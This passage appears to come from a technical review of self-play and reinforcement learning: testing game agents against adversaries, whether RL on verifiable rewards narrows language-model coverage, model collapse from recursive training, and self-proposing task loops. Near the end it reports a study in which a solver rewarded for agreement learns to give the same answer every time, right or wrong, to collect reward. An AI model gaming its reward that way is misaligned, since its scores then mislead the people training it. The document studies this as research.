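Singh describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. That cannot be right if the agents were playing only to win, because in a symmetric game where one side's win is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half of its games against any opponent, leaving ties aside. Either the agents had not reached an equilibrium, or the additional reward they received for locking tiles had led them away from winning.

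Singh then replaced the training partner with the random player in 20 per cent of games. Ten new runs averaged 77.1 per cent against the random player, ranging from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. However, the collapse comes from a single run, and the remedy trains the agent on the same opponent that Singh used to test it. The experiment shows that this training prevents failure against the random player, but not that it helps against other unfamiliar opponents.

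A high self-play score can be just as uninformative. In a run without rescaled inputs, one agent's recent win rate against its partner reached 97 to 100 per cent, but the finished agent beat the random player in 12.6 per cent of games.

### Rankings that depend on the opponents

In *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), how well a training recipe did depended on the opponents its agents faced. The study used ten runs and five recipes to train agents for Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. One recipe made agents play more often against fixed outside opponents and less often against copies of themselves. It did best against all four outside opponents in the tests: a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, its agents finished 17.7th on average.

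The choice of score also changed the winner. In a tournament with 50 agents, the agent that won the most games came eighth by number of opponents beaten. Among the top 20, 15 per cent of all possible trios formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If coin tosses had decided every pairing, the expected figure would be 25 per cent. The results were therefore more consistent than chance, but no single rating could describe them fully.

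Beating weak opponents by a wide margin and being hard to exploit are different abilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but only breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. An agent can therefore do well against fixed opponents and badly against strong ones, or the reverse, even when both results are measured correctly.

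### When self-play generalizes better

Self-play generalized better than training against fixed opponents in MARSHAL, which trains language models on strategic games, and in a study of the card game Big 2. Self-play has also worked well against human opponents in Go, where ELF OpenGo, which uses the same kind of self-play training as KataGo, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

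An agent trained against a fixed opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and little else. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against someone who plays rock slightly too often is to play paper every time, but an agent that learned this would lose every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent that improves along with it, so a trick stops working once the copy has learned to counter it. The same argument applies to language models that set their own problems, since the difficulty can rise with the model's ability.

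These results are consistent with the KataGo attacks, because self-play can prepare an agent for most opponents it will meet and still leave gaps that a determined opponent can find. Adding a few outside opponents to training may close some of these gaps, but developers need to test the agent against opponents it did not train with to find out whether it has.

### A test with three kinds of opponent

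Developers can combine these lessons in one protocol:

1. Freeze the agent and its settings, including the amount of search it will use in deployment.
2. At regular checkpoints, play it against the same fixed opponents, such as a random player, a rule-based program and several old versions.
3. Before release, play it against held-out opponents that had no role in training or in the choice of checkpoint. They should include people and programs that learned by other methods.
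4. Train new adversaries against the frozen agent, from several starting points and with a stated compute budget.
5. After any defence, train the adversaries again and repeat the earlier tests.

The fixed opponents provide a check from outside self-play, and they would have revealed the collapse in Singh's experiment. The held-out opponents test whether the agent can play well against opponents it has not faced. Once developers use a held-out opponent to improve the agent, it becomes one of the fixed opponents and the developers need a replacement. The adversaries search for the worst case, which the other two groups are unlikely to find. For example, Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years before Wang and colleagues published their attacks.

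The number of games also matters. For a win rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 games and about 3 with 1,000. An agent that wins every test game may still have a weakness. In one test, the original adversary lost all 50 games to an improved KataGo, but that result is still compatible with the adversary having a true win rate of nearly 6 per cent.

Developers should report the results for every opponent separately, along with how much search each side used, because an average would hide the one adversary that wins. They should also play each successful adversary against a weak baseline. If the baseline beats the adversary and the agent beats the baseline, the adversary has found a specific flaw in the agent rather than played better overall.

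A failed attack is weaker evidence about an agent's robustness than a successful one. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three versions of KataGo looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. The final adversary beat all three, even when they used a lot of search, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

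## Judging whether RL takes a language model beyond its starting point

A language model that trains on its own answers has no correct answers to learn from on problems it never solves, just as a Go adversary that never wins a game has no winning moves. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such training can teach a model anything it could not already do. The reference distribution in this dispute is the model's output before the training.

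### Learning from checked answers

RL with verifiable rewards trains a language model on its own answers to problems that a program can mark. The program may compare the final answer with a known solution or run the model's code against a set of tests. Unlike a frozen reward model, such a check does not become less accurate as the policy changes. In GRPO, one update works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, often eight.
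2. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

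If one answer in eight is correct, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a group adds nothing to the part of the update that depends on rewards. A group of eight correct answers adds nothing either, but in that case the model has little left to learn.

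If the model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, a group of G answers contains no correct one with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, puts this probability at 43 per cent when p = 0.1, 92 per cent when p = 0.01, and 98 per cent when p = 0.002.

The starting model therefore limits what RL can learn at first. This limit can change later because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems it sometimes solves can make it better or worse at problems that have never provided a training signal.

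### Counting what a model solves in many attempts

Researchers usually measure coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts, with pass@k. For one problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate

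$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one.

Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems with probability 0.05 per attempt. After training, it solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other. Mean pass@1 rises from 0.05 to 0.45, but pass@100 falls from about 0.99 to 0.50. The starting model scores higher once each model gets 14 or more attempts per problem. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a single attempt, but the starting model is better for someone who can run 100 attempts and check the answers reliably.

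A model that gets many attempts at a problem may reach the correct answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23 per cent of the time. Researchers who use large values of k therefore need to read some of the reasoning or choose tasks where guessing is very unlikely to work, such as programming problems with thorough tests.

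### Evidence that training narrows coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

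Guessing does not explain these results. The programming tests gave the same pattern. The researchers also read each model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the starting model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped only slightly.

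Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's solutions were already present in the starting model's output. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They then measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token of a text. Under the starting model, the trained model's answers had a perplexity as low as that of the starting model's own more typical answers.

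The perplexity test is weaker evidence than the coverage results. It used only two problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in an answer, so one decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4 per cent. An answer could therefore contain a step that the starting model would almost never take and still have an ordinary perplexity.

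Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics in three runs. On the test problems, average pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent, while pass@256 fell very slightly, from 69.1 to 68.3, with a standard deviation of 0.7 between runs. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, pass@256 rose from 96.2 to 97.2.

Zhou argues that the average hides a large loss on problems that the starting model solves in only about 0.2 to 10 per cent of attempts. On these problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points. But Zhou's counts of lost problems are inconsistent, with an average of 654 for this group and only 201 for all groups together. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, although one would expect to find a loss on problems that the model rarely solves.

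Two of Zhou's other results suggest that the narrowing is avoidable. In one, Zhou kept the model close to its starting distribution on problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and trained normally on the rest. Pass@1 rose to 29.0 and pass@256 to 73.0, both higher than with ordinary training. The other result comes from a single run. Stopping it after 300 of its 1,000 updates gave the same pass@1 as finishing it, but a pass@256 of 70.2 instead of 68.4. Some of the loss may therefore come from continuing to train after single-attempt accuracy has stopped improving.

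Whether rewarding correct answers makes a model narrower also depends on the training method. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters, score their answers and move the model towards the changes that scored well. After training on school mathematics, the GRPO models scored below their starting models on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. With the same kind of reward and a matched amount of computation, evolution strategies raised both measures on average, though GRPO gained more on pass@1.

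### Evidence that training can widen coverage

Cai and colleagues tried to make problems that a model can't solve usable for RL. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model had written for such problems, and continued with GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

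In total, the five models failed to solve 538 benchmark problems within 256 attempts before training and 350 afterwards. Cai and colleagues emphasize that 226 of the 538 became solvable. The starting models might also have solved some of those with another 256 attempts, since a problem with a success rate of 0.3 per cent goes unsolved in 256 attempts almost half the time. The net fall of 188 is a safer figure because it also counts the 38 problems that went from solved to unsolved.

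The teacher's solutions brought in information from outside the loop, so the gain can't be credited to RL alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can raise the whole pass@k curve. Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, ordinary RL and the full curriculum, so their results do not show how much each part of the curriculum contributed. Some starting scores were also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, solved only 16.7 per cent of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. If a limit on answer length cut its reasoning short, part of the gain could have come from learning to finish within the limit.

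In the same experiments, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 for a Llama model by 10 to 18 points on all three benchmarks, but raised it for Qwen3-8B on all three. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's pass@256 rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, slightly above its result with the curriculum. So RL often reduces coverage, but not always, even without a teacher.

Long, carefully controlled RL may also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, as evidence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites another study in which RL-trained models produced solutions that were absent from the starting model.

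*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found support for both sides. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after RL. With random sampling, the starting model solved these problems in 23.5 per cent of attempts on average, and solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. Short training mainly taught the model to format its answers properly, but longer training also improved its reasoning modestly.

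### What "could not solve it before" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to go beyond the starting model. It may mean that the starting model had no chance of producing a solution, that its chance was too small for a solution to appear in a practical number of attempts, or that it had the necessary skills but did not combine them.

A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so almost no text has a probability of exactly zero. But the sampling procedure can rule some tokens out entirely. Yue and colleagues, like Zhou, sampled test answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens, and with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95 per cent of the probability and excludes the rest.

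Suppose a model's two options for its next token have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025, and the top-p rule then removes the less likely option. A solution that starts with that option would never appear in the test, however large k was. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 when they trained models to compare algorithms, so training can reach some solutions that the test settings make much rarer. A claim about the starting model's limits should state how the answers were sampled.

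Whether a solution is too rare to sample depends on the number of attempts. Cai and colleagues calculate that if 256 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about 1.2 per cent. RL may also sample more answers to a problem than the test does. If training returns to a problem 100 times and samples eight answers each time, and the success rate stays at 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 55 per cent. RL could then learn from a solution that the starting model could already produce but that 256 test attempts had missed.

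RL can also reach very rare solutions by combining skills. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate per step to 0.9, it will solve the long problem about 35 per cent of the time, without ever having been rewarded for solving it. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) cite a study whose title claims that language models learn new skills in RL by composing old ones.

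In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL helped models apply strategies they already knew to longer problems, but it did not give them a strategy they lacked. Each model first learned to solve multi-step problems by reasoning only forwards, only backwards or, in one case, sometimes each way. With RL, much of their accuracy on problems of two to five steps then carried over to problems of six to nine steps. Models that knew only one direction levelled off at about 50 to 60 per cent, because they improved on one type of problem and hardly at all on the other. The model that knew both directions did better by learning which to use.

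Most of the evidence that RL adds no new abilities concerns solutions that the starting model can sample in tens or hundreds of attempts. It suggests that the RL recipes tested, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, mainly made the models produce those solutions more reliably. It does not show that longer training, or training on a better sequence of problems, would have the same limit. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given more RL could eventually overtake the starting model.

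### How entropy collapse reinforces itself

RL often makes a model's output more uniform, which researchers measure with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Here p(a) is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which average entropy began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero, which is called entropy collapse. Throughout the run, token updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it.

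The collapse can be a form of self-reinforcing drift. Suppose a model knows two equally good approaches to a problem, A and B. By chance, a group of eight answers contains four correct answers that use A, two correct answers that use B, and two wrong answers. Every correct answer has the same advantage, but A appears twice as often as B, so the update favours A twice as strongly. A is then more likely to appear in the next group, where it will probably gain again.

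Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this process with 300 possible answers, including two groups of correct ones that earned the same reward. Even when the two groups started equally probable, training made their probabilities diverge, generally faster when it drew fewer samples per update. In 832 of 900 runs, some of which started with unequal probabilities, one group became so rare that it would appear less than once per update on average. Only 2.6 per cent of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

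With unlimited samples, the equal groups would have stayed equal. The RL objective rewards all correct approaches equally, so approaches disappear in this simulation because of chance and the feedback that follows. The simulation leaves out much of what happens in a real model, where training on one problem affects the others, but it shows that an approach can disappear even if it is no worse than the rest.

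Accuracy can collapse in a similar way. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) describe a 7-billion-parameter model whose MATH500 score fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Its answers grew longer until they reached the length limit, and it almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format. Once nearly every answer in a group was wrong, the rewards contained little information that could have reversed the decline.

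### Why entropy alone is a poor indicator

Entropy can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it produces fewer distinct correct solutions. Suppose a model starts with two correct approaches, each with probability 0.25, and eight wrong answers that share the remaining 0.5 equally. The entropy over its complete answers is 2.08 nats. If training leaves only the two correct approaches, each with probability 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.69. If training instead leaves one correct approach and one wrong answer, each with probability 0.5, the entropy is also 0.69. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100% in the first case but stays at 50% in the second, where the model has also lost a correct approach.

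Yu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in practice. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six RL algorithms, with one run of each, and the algorithms ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, brought entropy close to zero early in training, yet the share of MATH500 problems solved with a single answer rose from 48.6 to 61 per cent for one model and from 36 to 71 per cent for the other. In all 12 trained models, wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones, so we should expect some loss of entropy when a model makes fewer mistakes.

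Entropy still gives some information about coverage. The GTPO models also had the lowest pass@64 at each size, below both starting models. But Yue and colleagues found that raising a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's did not fully restore its coverage. Higher temperature makes output more random without necessarily bringing back the approaches that training made rare.

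Counting correct strategies is more informative. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by method and calculated an effective number of strategies, which accounts for how often the model uses each one. Two strategies count as 2 if the model uses them equally often, but as only 1.38 if it uses one of them 90 per cent of the time. The trained models kept between 84 and nearly 100 per cent of their starting model's effective number, and those that kept more tended to have a higher pass@64. This relationship is tentative because there were only five or six models at each size.

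### Staying close to the starting model

On-policy RL usually forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, and the KL divergence from the starting model largely predicts how much a model forgets. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, this divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71 per cent in language models. To test whether RL itself reduced forgetting, they worked out which correct labels in the image task would change the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to the starting model, which RL tends to do because it learns from answers the model already gives.

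In most of the tests in *Retaining by Doing*, removing the explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference to forgetting, so the penalty does not explain why RL forgets less than supervised training. In a simple simulation, RL had this advantage only when the model could represent old and new behaviour separately, which let it learn the new behaviour and leave the old one largely intact. When the model had only a single peak of probability to move, RL forgot slightly more than supervised training.

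RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point, which helps explain why it rarely finds very unusual solutions. If the starting model solves a problem with probability p, the closest model that always solves it samples only from the starting model's correct answers, in the same proportions as before. Its divergence from the starting model, KL(trained ‖ starting), is ln(1/p), which is 3.0 for a success rate of 5 per cent and 13.8 for one in a million. A method that favours small changes will therefore reach common solutions first.

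But coverage shrinks because training works from small samples, not because the model stays close to its starting point. The successful model closest to the starting point keeps every correct approach in its original proportion. Tests of forgetting could also miss the lost approaches, because they usually measure average accuracy on other tasks, which hardly changes if a model loses solutions that it found only once in 100 attempts.

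A small divergence also does not rule out a large gain in ability. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1 to 90 per cent requires a divergence of at least 5.9, or only 0.006 per token in an answer of 1,000 tokens. A developer who looked only at the average change per token would see almost no difference, even though the model had gone from failing all eight attempts in nearly every group of eight to solving the problem nine times out of ten.

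## Training on self-written text and tasks over many rounds

In RL with verifiable rewards, the model writes the answers, but people usually supply the problems and a way to check the answers. In some other training loops, each new model learns from text that the previous one wrote. In others, a model writes the problems as well as the answers. Mistakes from one round can then enter the training data for the next.

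### A bell curve that learns from itself

The problem appears even in a loop without a neural network. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In round 1, we draw 100 samples from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. In round 2, we discard those samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted distribution and fit again.

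The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. They lie closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too low on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1 per cent a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its starting value, or about 37 per cent.

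A typical run loses more variance than that, because a few high-variance runs pull the average up. Half of all runs end below about 13 per cent of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias, but the median run still falls to about 36 per cent because random errors multiply. For example, a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the starting value. The distribution's mean also shifts randomly, typically by about 0.8 over the 100 rounds.

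Rare values disappear first. The table assumes that the variance has fallen to 37 per cent and the mean has stayed at 0:

| Distance from the mean | Share of values at the start | Share after 100 rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 9.8% | 3-fold |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 0.09% | 48-fold |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 0.00007% | 3,800-fold |

A value beyond 3 occurs once in 370 real observations, but the final model gives it a probability of one in 1.4 million. Its score on the −log P test therefore rises from 5.9 to 14.2. Such a value has become novel relative to the model, although it is no more unusual than before relative to the original data.

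A model that copies the frequencies in its sample can lose events. An event with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it never returns. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report a corresponding theoretical result for language models trained with no real data in the loop. All the probability ends up on one outcome, and each outcome's chance of being that outcome equals its original probability.

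In language models, a low sampling temperature or a strict top-p rule removes unlikely text from the next training set. Xie and Hu also list two sources of error that do not arise with the bell curve. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best model available.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) for the progressive degradation of models that learn from earlier models' output. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers can avoid collapse if they keep the real data and add each round's output to it, instead of replacing it.

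In the bell curve example, keeping all the earlier samples limits the loss of variance. If we fit the curve in round t to all 100t samples so far, including the 100 real ones, the expected loss in that round is only 1/(100t²). That is 1 per cent in round 1, 0.25 per cent in round 2 and 0.01 per cent in round 10. These losses add up to no more than about 1.6 per cent no matter how long the loop runs, even though the real samples make up only 1 per cent of the pool by round 100, but the training set grows by 100 samples every round.

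Real training budgets are limited, so Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained each new model on only 4,000 texts from a growing pool. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then added its output and some new human text to the pool. They measured the quality and diversity of the text.

On one set of Twitter posts, almost nothing changed when a sixteenth of each addition was synthetic, although Xie and Hu warn that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Losses grew as the synthetic share rose to an eighth and then a quarter, and levelled off at about a half.

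The amount of damage also depended on the human text. Two of the five datasets showed only small losses, and Wikipedia text deteriorated most at intermediate synthetic shares. To find out why, Kovač and colleagues split four of the datasets into 800 clusters and ran the loop on each. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more quality and diversity, while clusters of higher-quality text tended to lose less. These are correlations, but they make it unlikely that any one share of synthetic data is safe for all text. Text from one type of website had little effect on what the models wrote for another, so a loop could damage one domain and leave the others intact.

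Researchers don't agree on what "collapse" means. Xie and Hu use it for a decline in performance as synthetic data build up. Kovač and colleagues call any growing mismatch with human data a distribution shift, and reserve "collapse" for harmful shifts such as a loss of quality or diversity. In their experiments, repeated training could strengthen, weaken or reverse a model's political lean, depending on the human data. A weaker lean is a shift, but few people would call it a collapse. Other studies use the word for anything from a two-fifths drop in a benchmark score to a drop almost to zero, so anyone who claims that a model collapsed should say what it lost and how much.

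### Selection gives the drift a direction

The bell curve drifts because of chance. Most real loops also select, since a program, a model or a person decides which outputs to keep. If r(x) is the probability of keeping output x, then a model that learns the kept outputs perfectly has the distribution

$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,r(x)$$

A small bias in the filter can greatly change a model's output over many rounds, even if each round changes it only slightly. Suppose a model starts by giving two kinds of answer equally often, and each round the filter keeps every answer of the first kind and 90 per cent of the second. The first kind makes up 74 per cent of the output after 10 rounds and 99 per cent after 44.

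Filtering helps if it keeps correct answers and does harm if it keeps answers that merely look correct. Damien Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated human curation implicitly trains a model to satisfy the curators' preferences. The behavior the model converges to therefore depends on who or what selects its training data.

### Outside checks and self-approval

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compares filters that are independent of the model with filters that use the model's own judgement. Four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters each went through five rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those.

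One outside filter kept programs that compiled, and the other rejected short or repetitive ones. One self-filter kept the quarter of programs that the model found most probable. The other kept the quarter with the highest self-rating, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the words "good" and "bad" as a verdict on its program. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ programming problems solved per attempt, with the better filter of each type after round 5:

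| Model | Before the loop | No filter | Better outside filter | Better self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

All four models got worse under every filter, and self-approval did best for three of them. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, two of the models did best with no filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind requires outside verification, but their results show instead that the outside filters they tried were not enough.

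Those filters did improve the properties they checked. In round 5, 90 per cent of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder trained on passed an execution test when the filter required them to compile, compared with 33 per cent without a filter and 32 per cent with a self-filter. But a program can compile and run without solving the problem, and no filter tested whether the programs solved it.

The case against self-approval rests mainly on a theorem. If the model gives the same acceptance probability κ to everything it is likely to write, the filter multiplies every probability by κ, and rescaling them to sum to one cancels it out. The model then trains on the same distribution as it would with no filter. The proof is sound, but there is little evidence that models come to accept all their likely outputs at the same rate. With SantaCoder, the probability-based filter became more lenient, accepting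 17 per cent of programs in round 1 and 24 per cent in round 5. With StarCoder2, its acceptance rate ended where it began. The self-rating filter always kept a quarter, so its acceptance rate can't show whether its judgement was getting worse.

Single runs are also noisy. With the compile filter, the model kept 23 per cent of its starting HumanEval score. When the researchers reversed 5 per cent of the filter's decisions at random, the model kept only 4 per cent, but when they reversed 20 per cent, it kept 26 per cent. More errors should not help, so differences of a few points between filters mean little. In another test, adding 5 per cent of fresh, verified programs appeared to make the decline worse, but this may also be noise.

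### When the judges change too

A human filter is an outside check only as long as the model doesn't change what people want. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model the case in which it does. Users choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on their choices, and their taste moves towards what the model shows them:

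$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,p_{ref} + \eta\,C(p_t,w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

Here p_ref is a fixed set of real data and η is the synthetic share of the training data. C is the distribution of outputs users choose. The vector w describes which features users like, φ̄ is the average of those features in the new model's output, and β is how fast taste changes.

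If all the training data are synthetic, the loop can settle on any single item that users can tell apart from the others. The model then produces only that item and users want only that item, so the model is performatively stable. An item with a large enough early advantage takes over, so this is self-reinforcing drift. With enough real data in every round, the loop settles at the same point wherever it starts.

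Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and ten classes of picture. When simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90 per cent of the training images were real, each class stayed near 10 per cent whichever preference the users began with.

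The experiment is weak evidence about changing tastes. It used β = 0.01, so the initial preference still had 82 per cent of its weight after 20 rounds, and a fixed preference would have produced much the same result. The theorem also doesn't explain why 90 per cent real data was enough for the loop to settle. With users as selective as those in the experiment, it guarantees a single resting point only if fewer than about one training example in ten billion is synthetic. As with repeated retraining in performative prediction, the loop settled under far milder conditions than the proof requires.

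### Models that set their own problems

In the newest training loops, a proposer writes problems for a solver, and both roles are trained with reinforcement learning. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems that challenge the solver, so the difficulty should rise as the solver improves.

Two systems from 2025 represent the main designs. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes Absolute Zero as a single model that writes and solves programming tasks. A computer runs the code to establish the right answers. R-Zero uses two models that start as identical copies, one to write math problems and one to solve them. It can't check the answers by running code, so it relies on agreement among the solver's answers.

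Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, give R-Zero's reward. If a is the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer earns

$$\min(a,\,1-a)$$

as long as a is within set limits, and nothing otherwise. With limits of 0.3 and 0.7, a problem on which half of the attempts agree earns 0.5, one with 70 per cent agreement earns 0.3, and one with 90 per cent agreement earns nothing. The solver then trains on the problems within the limits, with its own most common answer as the correct one.

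This reward can't separate hard problems from badly posed ones, since both produce disagreement. In runs by Dineen and colleagues, the share of the proposer's stated answers that were correct fell from between 56 and 81 per cent in the first round to about 32 to 39 per cent in the last.

### A gate on the tasks

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that keep such a loop stable: which tasks enter the training pool, and how attempts at those tasks are rewarded. A 4-billion-parameter model served as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver had to predict the output. A gate admitted a task only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

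The solver's reward had two versions. The grounded version rewarded answers that matched the program's real output. The agreement version scored each of 16 answers by the fraction of the 16 that were the same, so an answer that appeared 12 times scored 0.75 whether or not it was right. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, where success meant matching the real output in the grounded version and matching the output the proposer gave in the agreement version.

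The researchers repeated the experiment in a small language of 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training. Before training, it was about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the small language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
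| On | Grounded | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

All the rewards, even agreement, worked with the gate on, but none worked in Python with it off. Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the gate and that a better reward can't replace it.

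Without the gate, the two solver rewards failed for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement among its answers can earn that reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. In the ungated Python runs, the gap between its reward and its accuracy rose to almost 1, the maximum, within about 200 steps. By then all 16 answers to a task usually matched, which left the solver without a training signal. The grounded reward, which compares the solver's answer with the program's real output, failed because the pool filled with programs whose output could change from run to run, and matching such an output teaches the solver nothing. Some of these programs depended on Python's random ordering of items, and others on how the computer displayed decimals.

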